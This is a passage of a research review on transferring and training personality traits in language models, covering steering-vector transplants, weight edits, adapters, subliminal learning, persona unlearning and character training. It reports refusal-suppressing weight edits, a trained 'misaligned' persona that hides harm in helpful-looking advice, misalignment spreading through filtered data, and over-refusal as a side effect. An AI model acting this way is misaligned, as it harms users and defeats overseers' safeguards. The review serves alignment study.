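German carried over almost perfectly and Hungarian hardly at all. Languages that are common in web text did better, probably because the maps were trained on web text. For French, the 9B model's own direction almost failed, while the one from the smaller model worked well. A native direction is therefore not always an upper limit on how well a transplant can work, and a transplant can look good by comparison because the recipient's own direction was bad.

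Directions for following format instructions, such as writing in capitals, carried over less well, especially from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect two causes. They built these directions at the last token of a chat prompt, just after the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, but fitted the maps on web text without such tokens. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples. The first problem could affect persona vectors too, since researchers usually build them from chats. Fitting the map on chats instead would be easy to try.

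In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) carried directions between model families. Their source was Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 labelled features, used as a dictionary of concepts. Using 500,000 text samples, they fitted a rotation from this dictionary to other models. The method relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large enough models converge on similar internal structures whatever their design.

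In the comparison with native steering, Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards ten concepts, including gardening, cars, and dogs and cats. The score is the percentage of the possible increase in continuations mentioning the concept that steering achieved. If 10% of continuations mention gardening without steering and 55% do with it, the increase is 45 of a possible 90 percentage points, so the score is 50.

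| Llama layer steered | Llama's own direction | Direction from Gemma | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

On average, the carried directions scored 5.6 points below the native ones, keeping about 85% of the native effect. At layer 19, where native steering was strongest, they kept 72%. An ordinary least-squares map did barely better than random, and in a related test it got worse as the training data grew, so the choice of map evidently matters a lot. The score also doesn't measure coherence, and mentioning gardening more often is not a change in a model's character.

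### Values from a weak model to a strong one

*CONTRANS* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper with the most ambitious goal, which was to align a large model with little compute by transplanting values from a small one that had already gone through alignment training. The method takes a difference between mean activations at each layer of the small model, translates it with a least-squares map, and adds it to the large model.

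They derived their honesty direction by comparing TruthfulQA questions accompanied by an instruction to be honest with the same questions accompanied by an instruction to be dishonest. They then transferred the direction from 7-billion-parameter models to larger base models of the same lineage and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

| Recipient (base model) | No vector | Vector from 7B base | Vector from 7B assistant | Recipient's own assistant version, no vector |
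|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 19.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 36.7% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 17.9% | 25.1% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| Code LLaMA 13B | 17.3% | 27.2% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 22.1% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Code LLaMA 70B | 19.6% | 31.7% | 33.4% | 23.7% |

The two 70B base models ended up more accurate than their own assistant versions, which at first glance suggests that values transferred well from weaker models to stronger ones.

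In the third column, a vector from a small *base* model, which had no alignment training, produced about nine tenths of the gain in the two 70B models and between 40 and 65% of it in the 13B ones. The transferred effect was therefore mostly not a product of alignment. Dong and colleagues conclude that a transplant works by activating concepts the recipient already has, which fits Du's results. A base model is trained on plenty of honest and dishonest text, so it already has a concept of honesty that a vector can activate.

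They also transplanted six emotions from the 7B LLaMA into larger ones. When a scenario described a different emotion, the steered model tended to name the transplanted one. This shows a change in how the model labelled text, but doesn't show that the model itself wrote angrily or cheerfully. The other value they transplanted was toxicity, which they tested on Toxigen, a set of prompts designed to elicit racially biased answers.

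Later work has improved the methods and controls more than it has widened the range of values studied. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* lists two further studies from 2025, by Bello and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, that carried steering vectors between model sizes and families. Its own experiments added the comparison at equal side effects, and Kim and Han removed the need for a fitted map. But the truthfulness tests still score given answers, so they don't measure whether the recipient stays honest when lying would be advantageous. Herbster and colleagues did test this, but within one model.

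### A close match that did not help

Closely matching a receiving model's activations does not guarantee successful transfer. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to send Pythia-160M's reasoning on individual questions to Pythia-410M, using 396 questions that require combining several facts. They translated the sender's activations with a linear map. The transfer failed even though the translated activations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's real activations.

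| What the receiver got | Answers containing the right one |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| The sender's notes as text, in place of the original context | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added at strength 0.01 | 9.3% |
| Translated activations, blended in at 30% | 4.9% |
| Translated activations, replacing its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.6% |
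| Its own activations, put back | 8.8% |

A mismatch in length caused part of the failure. Zhang and Xin trained the map on activations scaled to length 1, so its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the receiver's own activations averaged 68.7. Replacing the receiver's activations with the map's outputs left almost no signal at that layer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it didn't reveal the mismatch. Rescaling the outputs barely helped, so the translated directions must also have been wrong in a way that affected the result.

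A cosine of 0.97 is consistent with that. Activations usually share a large component whatever the text, so two activations can have a high cosine even if they differ in everything else, like (10, 1) and (10, −1) in the whitening example. If the details of a question are in the small remainder, a map can match very well on average and still lose them. The test with the wrong question fits this explanation, because activations from a different question did about as badly as those from the right one.

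A benefit would also have been hard to find in this experiment. The receiver could barely do the task, and the sender was smaller still. Even the sender's written notes didn't help, so there may have been nothing useful to send. The only test of a gentle intervention added a vector at most about 1% as long as the receiver's activations, far below the 20 to 30% at which Nadaf's persona direction began to have large effects.

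So the result is only weak evidence against transplanting traits. Replacing an activation discards everything the receiver has computed at that point, and the substitute has to be right in every direction that matters for that question and token. Adding a trait vector keeps what the receiver has computed and applies the same shift throughout. The vector comes from averaging many examples, which cancels much of the map's error, and a researcher can increase its strength if the direction is somewhat off. Zhang and Xin similarly distinguish their single reasoning state from a model-wide trait, and note that traits can pass between models through training data. Their result does show that a high cosine similarity doesn't prove a translation will work.

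### What has been carried, and what has not

Sorted by what the recipient actually did, the evidence is thin on character:

| What researchers carried | Across families? | What changed in the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | Yes | Written answers: more "I don't know" |
| Refusal | Yes | Written answers: more safe ones |
| Sentiment and emotion | Yes | Tone of short continuations, or odds of positive words |
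| Truthfulness | Yes | Scores of given answers |
| Topics | Yes | Subject of 50-token continuations |
| Languages and formats | No, between sizes | Language or layout of answers |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Nothing: detection only |

Refusal and admitting ignorance are narrow dispositions, and the recipient models already had both. Nobody in these studies transferred a persona vector for evil, sycophancy or humour from one family to another and then read the recipient's output, and nobody tested depth.

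Chen and colleagues sorted the features of their models into structural ones, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, which depend on meaning. Structural features carried over between models fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either well or hardly at all. Character traits depend on meaning, so success with one trait may be a poor guide to whether another will carry over.

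The missing experiment would take little work, because Chen's team at Anthropic already built persona vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a map between the two models needs only a few thousand texts, preferably including chats. A researcher could add to each model the evil and sycophancy vectors translated from the other, then have a judge score the written answers. The same test would be run with the model's own vectors and with random vectors, all at strengths that cause equal side effects. Sycophancy would be the more informative trait to test, because ordinary assistants already flatter a little, while an evil vector would have to produce behavior that both models' training discourages.

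## Making the change permanent: edited weights, trait adapters and training data

A transplanted direction works only while software keeps adding it to the activations. To make the trait permanent, a researcher has to change the model's weights, either by writing the direction into them or by training.

### Writing a direction into a model

Each layer ends in a matrix W that turns an internal list of numbers z into Wz, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Steering adds αd whatever z is. Changing W can't reproduce this, because Wz doubles when z doubles and is zero when z is zero, and a constant does neither. A bias can, since a bias is a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its output:

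Wz → Wz + αd

Storing a steering vector as a bias gives the same activations as adding the vector at every token. Llama models normally have no bias where the vector is added, so a researcher has to create one. The vectors that made Qwen3-4B-Base answer as an assistant could be stored as one bias per layer. However, a bias also acts on the user's prompt, while many researchers steer only the answer.

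A researcher can ablate a direction û without adding anything to the model, by editing the weights W so that their output has no component along û. Nadaf edited weights in this way, but the misaligned disposition still returned when he injected its direction.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use a version with an adjustable strength a:

W → W + a ûûᵀW

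Setting a = −1 ablates the direction û, values between −1 and 0 weaken the trait, and values above 0 amplify it. Amplification multiplies what a layer already writes along û, so a = 0.5 raises 0.2 to 0.3 but leaves zero at zero. This edit can therefore strengthen an existing trait but can't install a new one, which adding a bias might do.

A model can also learn to imitate its steered self. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* describes the method. The steered model writes answers, and an unsteered copy trains on them until it gives every next token the same probability as the steered model does. The training minimises the KL divergence:

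KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the steered model's probability for a token, q is the copy's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the steered model gives "brilliant" 60% and "fine" 40%, while the copy gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.6 × log 6 + 0.4 × log 0.44, or about 0.75. It falls to zero as the copy's percentages approach 60 and 40.

This differs from Drake and Eberstadt's attempt to install a persona by steering during training, which had no lasting effect. They steered the model that was learning, so the vector was already producing part of the persona. Here the vector steers only the model that supplies the answers, and the copy has to produce the trait without it. The project took a weekend, and it is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence of how well the method works.

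### Ordinary fine-tuning after the edit

Glass and colleagues tested whether edits to the weight matrices last, using five assistants of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and SOLAR families. One edit amplified brevity and cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. The other suppressed refusals of harmful requests, which fell from 90% to 6%.

They then trained every weight of the edited models further, in one of two ways. One was fine-tuning on about 262,000 general example answers. The other was reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring the answers. They measured how much of each edit's effect was left:

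share left = (before edit − after training) / (before edit − after edit)

A share above 100% means training pushed the behaviour further in the edit's direction, and a negative share means the behaviour went back past its starting point.

| Edit | Left after fine-tuning on examples | Left after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity, average | 73% | 103% |
| Brevity, range over models | −3% to 122% | 95% to 113% |
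| Suppressed refusal, average | 31% | 98% |
| Suppressed refusal, range over models | −4% to 56% | 89% to 101% |

Under fine-tuning, the installed brevity lasted better than the removal of refusal. This is the opposite of what one would expect if removing a trait were always easier, but the comparison isn't fair. The fine-tuning data contained roughly 260 refusals (about 0.1% of examples) and hardly any examples that worked against brevity. The models had also learned refusal thoroughly before the edit. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages directly, since refusal rates can't go beyond 0 or 100% and answer lengths have no such limit.

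The brevity result is also weaker evidence that the edit installed the trait than it appears in the table. Every test question ended with a request for a very brief summary, so the edit made the models obey that request more strongly rather than making them brief unasked. Fine-tuning may also have shortened some answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85 tokens after the edit and 70 after fine-tuning, and Glass and colleagues did not report brevity for unedited models given the same fine-tuning.

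They did run that control for reinforcement learning, where unedited models ended at 96 tokens and edited ones at 59. The gap narrowed from 47 tokens before training to about 37 after it, so by that measure a little under 80% of the effect survived, which is still a good result.

Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even in SOLAR, where both behaviours returned to their original levels. It changed the weights about three times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but almost none of that change restored the old pattern. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way. Glass and colleagues suspect that the original direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but they did not test this by steering the retrained models.

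Confirming that an edit is still present in the weights is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave. Grant and colleagues found a related problem when blocking the evil trait's direction did not stop training from producing the trait.

### Traits as weight differences

Fine-tuning can install a trait without an activation direction, and the resulting weight change can then be treated much like a vector. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), researchers trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits, using a form of character training that starts from a written description of the trait. They repeated the work, with less testing, on Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 32 billion parameters.

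If B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the weight changes from two adapters, a researcher can apply both at chosen strengths:

W → W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Setting s₁ to 2 doubles the first change, and setting it to −1 reverses it. Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other trait, usually with little loss of ability. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, both traits ended up close to the level each adapter produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

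Gemma 3 27B's replies become increasingly frustrated over several turns when a user keeps giving it impossible puzzles. The adapter for low neuroticism reduced this frustration, and reversing the adapter for high neuroticism had a similar effect.

The side effects included changes in safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, perhaps because the written description of agreeableness included concern for others. Raising it made the model more resistant to manipulative prompts but also made it refuse more harmless ones. Adding the high-conscientiousness adapter kept much of the benefit with few extra refusals.

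Some of these changes come from the training procedure rather than the trait. The researchers trained a control adapter on a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. One test measures how often a model apologises after a user wrongly corrects it, and the control changed that rate almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. If the researchers had compared the high-agreeableness adapter only with the untouched model, they would have attributed the whole change to agreeableness.

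Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied the same arithmetic to fully fine-tuned models. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for the high and low end of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues per version. Subtracting the original weights θ from a trained version's weights gives a personality vector φ, which they scaled by α and added to a model as θ + αφ. They interviewed the models with questions from a standard personality inventory, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

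| Trait | Low version | Original | High version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

Agreeableness fell much further than it rose, and neuroticism did the opposite, because the original assistant is already agreeable and fairly calm. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with steering, which barely strengthened traits the assistant already had.

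Varying α changed the trait score smoothly, with correlations above 0.9 between the two. This method could set agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9, while a method that adjusts individual neurons covered only 3.0 to 4.2. Setting α above 1 made the trait stronger than in the fine-tuned model. For example, with the low-agreeableness vector at α = 2, the model called the reader "just a pawn in my game".

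Setting all five traits at once was harder. Instruction-following dropped when the strengths added up to more than 2, so Sun and colleagues kept each one at 0.4 or below. The best merging method discarded a random half of each vector's changes and enlarged the rest, so that the vectors interfered less with one another. The correlation between the intended and measured trait levels then averaged 0.65, compared with 0.83 for describing the personality in the prompt. The two methods were about equal on word choice in a free self-description, at 0.30 and 0.29. *Persona Cartography* found a similar limit when combining five adapters on the same Llama model, where losses on MMLU became much more likely above a total strength of about 2. The larger models it tested lost less on MMLU.

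### Why the recipient needs the same base

A weight difference is a set of changes to individual weights, so it makes sense only if each weight has the same function in the recipient. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's behaviour, but a weight difference made for the old arrangement would then alter the wrong neurons. Separately trained models don't share an arrangement, even if their designs are identical. An activation direction is easier to translate because it needs a map only for the residual stream, while a weight difference would also need a match for the neurons inside every layer.

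The recipient doesn't have to be an exact copy of the source, however. The Big Five adapters still worked on a model made by averaging the weights of a base model and its assistant version, even when the assistant contributed only 25%. Scores were worse for mixtures closer to the base model, but that may be because base models are bad at answering questionnaires.

Sun and colleagues added their personality vectors to a Korean-language model, an image-reading model and models that play historical characters, and report that the traits transferred. All of these recipients were built on Llama 3.1 8B. The merged models contained 140% of the personality vector but only 60% of the recipient's own difference from the original Llama, so that difference interfered less with the trait than it would have in an unaltered recipient.

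### Unlearning a persona

Most removal experiments test whether a model stops showing a trait by default. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, set the harder goal of a model that doesn't show the trait even when a system prompt instructs it to. They tried this with five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) on six models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

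Making a model forget particular answers was a poor way to remove a persona. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with a standard unlearning method to forget its own rude answers, it reproduced those answers less closely, but its new answers were nearly as rude. Two other methods appeared to remove most of the rudeness, but only because the models no longer wrote readable text.

The method that Li and colleagues propose, called PACE, starts from a persona direction built from 400 pairs of answers. In each pair the model answers one question twice, once in the bad persona and once in a good counterpart, such as honest support in place of flattery. Training then changes the model's activation at the end of a prompt that asks for the bad persona, just before the answer begins:

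loss = max(0, s − s′ + m) + λ(1 − cos)

The number s is how far that activation extends along the persona direction, and s′ is the same measurement for the good prompt in the original model. The first term falls to zero once s is at least m below s′, so training stops pushing s lower. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the model for matching the good prompt's activation in everything except the persona direction.

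Both terms matter. For sycophancy in Gemma 4 12B, on a scale where 100 means no trace of the persona, pushing along the direction alone reached 18, matching the rest alone reached 15, and doing both reached 59. This resembles the repair of the bad-advice model, where supplying activations from the clean parent worked much better than deleting a direction.

The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the same scale. In the adaptive test, another language model rewrote the request five times after reading the replies, and only the worst answer counted. General ability is the average of four benchmarks, and it started at 68.7.

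| Persona | Before | After PACE | After PACE, adaptive requests | General ability after PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 64.3 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100 | 91.5 | 66.1 |

The removal also worked with newly written instructions and questions, where every persona scored at least 95, and no score fell below 86.5 in five-turn conversations. Impoliteness did not return when the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese, French, Spanish and German. Sycophancy and hallucination partly returned under adaptive requests, and they may be harder to remove because an ordinary assistant already does a little of both. Results also varied between models. The sycophancy score was 100 in Llama 3.3 70B but only 53 in Gemma 4 31B.

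Some of the perfect scores came from evasive answers. When asked whether to spend an emergency fund on a medical bill, the edited Llama declined to give personalised advice and offered "some general guidance" instead. The judge gave this answer 100 for the absence of rudeness and 50 for quality. Average quality in this model rose for four of the five personas and fell for the fifth, hallucination.

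Li and colleagues did not train the edited models further and list this as future work. Given what happened to the suppressed behaviour in the five edited assistants, further training is the test most likely to change the conclusions.

### Copying a trait through text

A trait can also pass between models through training data, sometimes through text with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, became fond of owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after filtering the data. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models.

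A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let both models start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the first one its trait. On any piece of text, the outputs of the two models then differ by about GΔ, where G records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the second model to copy the first by gradient descent, with a squared error and a small step size η, changes its weights by ηGᵀGΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

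Δ · (ηGᵀGΔ) = η‖GΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So the step never leads away from the first model's weights, whatever the text is about. If the second model started from other weights, it would have a different matrix in place of Gᵀ, and nothing would tie its step to Δ. In effect this is another way of moving a weight difference, and it has the same requirement.

Text that openly displays a character doesn't have this limit, at least in principle. Researchers tested this with a persona that circulated online among GPT-4o users and described itself as awakened. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on the same 50 conversations in the persona's style. To measure how fine-tuning had changed the weights' effect on preferences, they removed the persona's prompt and had each model rate this identity and six others from −2 to 2. GPT-4o's preference for the persona over the average alternative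 rose from −1.08 to +1.38, while Llama's rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

With the persona's prompt restored, the Llama version looked much more convincing. When a GPT-4o model with the persona was shown pairs of answers and had to pick its own, it did no better than chance against Llama's. It did even worse against a GPT-4o that had the same prompt but no fine-tuning, usually mistaking that model's answers for its own. The persona did cross between model families, but mostly through the prompt, which could produce a convincing copy on its own. The test therefore gives little reason to credit the fine-tuning.

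The routes make quite different demands on the recipient:

| Route | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|
| Direction stored as a bias | The source's axes, or a map to its own |
| Direction amplified or deleted in the matrices | The same, and for amplification some of the trait already present |
| Imitating its steered self | A direction that steers it well, and training |
| Adapter or personality vector | The same base weights |
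| Persona unlearning | The ability to play both the bad persona and its counterpart, and training |
| Unrelated text from a model with the trait | The same base weights as that model, and training |
| Text that shows the trait | Enough understanding of the text to learn from it, and training |

The last requirement is not always met. *Persona Cartography* also tried its training on a model pretrained only on text from before 1930. The training failed until the researchers rewrote the trait descriptions and questions in the language of the 1920s, and even then only some of the adapters changed the model's character.

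## Character training tested against prompts and steering

AI companies give their assistants a character mainly by training them. Anthropic added character training with Claude 3, according to Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products*, but as of mid-2026 little had been published about how the method works or what it costs. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first open version and compared it with system prompts and activation steering. The trained characters were the hardest to dislodge, but the steering used for comparison was roughly tuned. Later work found that the same characters weaken outside ordinary chat.

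### From a constitution to a character

Maiya and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They began each of 11 personas with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The one for humour includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (which puts the good of humanity first) and misaligned (which hides harm in advice that looks helpful).

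The next stage is preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher and answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student, which is the model being trained, answers the same prompts with no instructions. Training then makes the student favour the teacher's answer c over its own ordinary answer r, by minimising

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

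Here π is the probability the student now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the bracket to 20, the loss falls to 0.13. The student's input never includes the constitution, so it has to learn to answer in character by default. It may also pick up GLM habits unrelated to the character.

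In the last stage, the researchers trained the student on 12,000 transcripts of its own writing. They collected 10,000 of these by giving it ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and sampling 1,000 responses to each. The other 2,000 were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the student. The transcripts contain details that aren't in the constitution. For instance, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

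This recipe produces one adapter for each persona and model, 33 in all. *Persona Cartography* used a variant of it to train its Big Five adapters.

### Which traits the models choose

Maiya and colleagues tested models' personalities through their behaviour, because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match how they act. They gave each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one to adopt without saying which it chose. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and a judge guessed which trait it had picked. From 25,000 of these choices they calculated an Elo score for each trait. Elo is the rating used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing.

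Training strengthened the expected traits and weakened their opposites, even though the constitutions describe only wanted behaviour. The loving and flourishing characters both became less arrogant, but the flourishing one showed more concern for ethics and less sycophancy than the loving one.

Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. So the recipe can give different models much the same character, which copying a direction has not been shown to do. But some of the agreement may have other causes. All three students learned from GLM, and GLM was also the judge. Training also spread the scores further apart, so random errors had less effect on the rankings. Training each student on GLM's answers without a constitution would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared teacher.

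### Telling a model to break character

For the main comparison, Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 new prompts and added an instruction meant to end any role-play. One of the eight instructions was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Others asked for a neutral tone, for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or for whatever felt "most like you".

A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. It was trained on answers from all four methods (system prompts, steering, preference training alone and the full recipe), collected without the instructions to break character. Including all four was fair, since a classifier trained only on answers from the fine-tuned models might not have recognised the same traits in answers from the other methods. The score was F1, which penalises both missed personas and false identifications and has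 a maximum of 1.

| Method | Result when told to break character |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Often fell back into the ordinary assistant's manner |
| Steering | Much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma, poor in Qwen |
| Preference training only | Better on average than prompting or steering |
| Full recipe | Best average score |

The test may not measure depth in the same way for each method. A system prompt assigns a role, so a model that stops when the user says to stop is only obeying the later instruction. A steered persona may persist only because the software keeps adding the vector. The result bears on the assistant's default behavior only for the fine-tuned models, and even there the eight instructions differ. If a sarcastic model stays sarcastic when asked to respond as it normally would, its default has changed, but if it stays sarcastic when asked for a neutral tone,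 it may just be bad at following instructions.

A second test avoids this problem because it gives no instruction about style. The original model, before any character training, answered a question in its usual manner. The trained model then had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". These are the F1 scores for the second answer:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
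| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full recipe | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on self-reflection clearly helped. In a later replication, the same fully trained models scored 0.94, 0.86 and 0.91 on ordinary first answers, so the unfamiliar opening does not seem to have lowered their scores. This is the best evidence that the training method changes the default character, though it covers only two turns and leaves out prompting and steering.

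### Coherence, and a weak steering baseline

Maiya and colleagues also had GLM compare pairs of answers and pick the more coherent one. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that the full recipe won.

| Full recipe against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
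| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Preference training only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The result against prompting in Gemma is close to even, with a standard error of 6.2 points. GLM might favour text that resembles its own, since it was the teacher. But the models with only preference training copied GLM most directly and also lost to the full recipe, so this bias can't explain all the results.

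The bigger problem is the steering, because the team did not report a search for the best strength or layer. They set one strength for each model by hand (0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma) and added vectors at every layer from about an eighth to seven eighths of the way through the model. Chen's team had tested layers separately and steered at the best one. The vectors in this comparison also came from answers to a single request, "please talk about anything", with and without the constitution, instead of from questions chosen to bring out each trait.

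The steering in the published example of sarcasm seems to have been too strong. Llama wrote in capitals about vaccines and then strung dozens of words together with hyphens. Better steering was possible in these models. Izawa's team, for example, steered only three attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B, the model on which Maiya's steering did worst, and got far more humour without losing coherence.

Newer methods set the strength more carefully. *Persona Dosing* (2026) uses calibration to choose an intervention for a requested average trait score. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate successful prompting in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and leaves out most incoherent examples. Neither replaces rerunning Maiya's comparison with a sweep of strengths and layers for each persona. Until then, the results are best read as showing that character training beat hand-tuned steering. It may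 well beat good steering too, at least on coherence, but there isn't enough evidence here to tell. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the work, reports in *Opening the black box of character training* that the training was much easier to get working than the steering.

Character training usually reduced ability only slightly. The loving and flourishing models stayed within a few points of the originals on most benchmarks, but both Qwen versions lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA. The misaligned Llama fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, probably because its constitution includes instructions to give misleading advice.

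### Work emails and competing prompts

In 2026 another team tested the released models as agents. Each model got a long system prompt with a list of tools, a task from a user and simulated results from its tool calls, and the run continued until it sent an email. The team ran Maiya's classifier on the body of the email. They used ten personas, leaving out the misaligned one because they lacked access to it.

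The F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.94 on chat answers and 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails, where guessing would give about 0.09. Models with preference training alone scored 0.18 to 0.26, so the self-reflection stage helped here too.

Much of the character therefore seems to depend on the chat format, but the experiment changed several things at once. The classifier was trained only on chat answers, and people also write more soberly in work emails than in conversation. Asking the same models to write the same emails in an ordinary chat would separate the effect of the tool loop from the effect of the email.

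Changing the topic seems to matter less, at least for some traits. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), models trained to flatter users on one topic flattered them about as much on others. An unsafe persona's spread to new topics depended on which layers training had changed.

A system prompt can also work against a trained character. *Side Effects of Character Training* tests this in Qwen2.5 7B with the released loving, sarcastic and misaligned adapters. The researchers combined each adapter with each of the three constitutions as a system prompt, and had language models compare the nine versions' answers to moral dilemmas. They then worked out how much of the variation in scores came from the training and how much from the prompt.

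| Quality being scored | Due to training | Due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The loving model stayed loving under hostile prompts, while a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour. Both were trained the same way, so the difference must come from the character or from what Qwen was like before this training. The researchers suspect the latter, since Qwen's earlier training had already made it helpful and harmless. On that view, a trained character's robustness depends partly on how well it fits the earlier training, which makes a malicious character easier to remove.

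Training also had effects that the constitutions did not specify. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 Elo points higher for misalignment than the original Qwen, while the model trained to be misaligned scored 115 points higher. Prompting for sarcasm had no such effect. Training a model to have a harmless-sounding trait can therefore also give it a worse one, although models trained to be malicious may be unreliable judges of malice.

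Later training is the remaining test of how deep a trained character goes, and the evidence so far is indirect. *Context Awareness* describes fine-tuning character-trained models on data meant to cause emergent misalignment. In Qwen2.5 7B, all 11 personas lowered the rate of seriously misaligned answers compared with a model that had no character training. Most did so in Llama 3.1 8B. Even the poetic and mathematical characters gave protection, so good values alone can't explain it. The result also doesn't show that the characters themselves survived, since a poetic model could stay harmless but stop writing poetically.

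### A trained attitude to risk

Tone of voice is fairly easy to train into a model. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train a disposition that shows only in a model's choices. They wanted an AI that would rather accept a modest, certain payment than gamble on seizing much more, because people could then afford to pay a misaligned system to cooperate.

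They defined the target exactly. An agent with wealth x has utility

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

so each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount the agent likes equally well:

CE = −100 ln(average of e^(−0.01X))

For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 = 0.684, and the certainty equivalent is about $38. The agent would take a sure $39 over the gamble, but would take the gamble over a sure $37.

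At larger stakes the rule leads to extreme choices. One test question offers a choice between a 14% chance of losing $70,000 with an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and a 22% chance of the same loss with a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The second option is worth nearly 50 times as much on average, but the target agent picks the first because its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of the loss.

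Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of a risk-averse constitution and trained adapters for two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. Each model generated its own answers and was trained to match the probabilities from a copy of itself that had the constitution in its prompt. The training prompts were open-ended decisions and included no menus of numerical gambles like those in the test.

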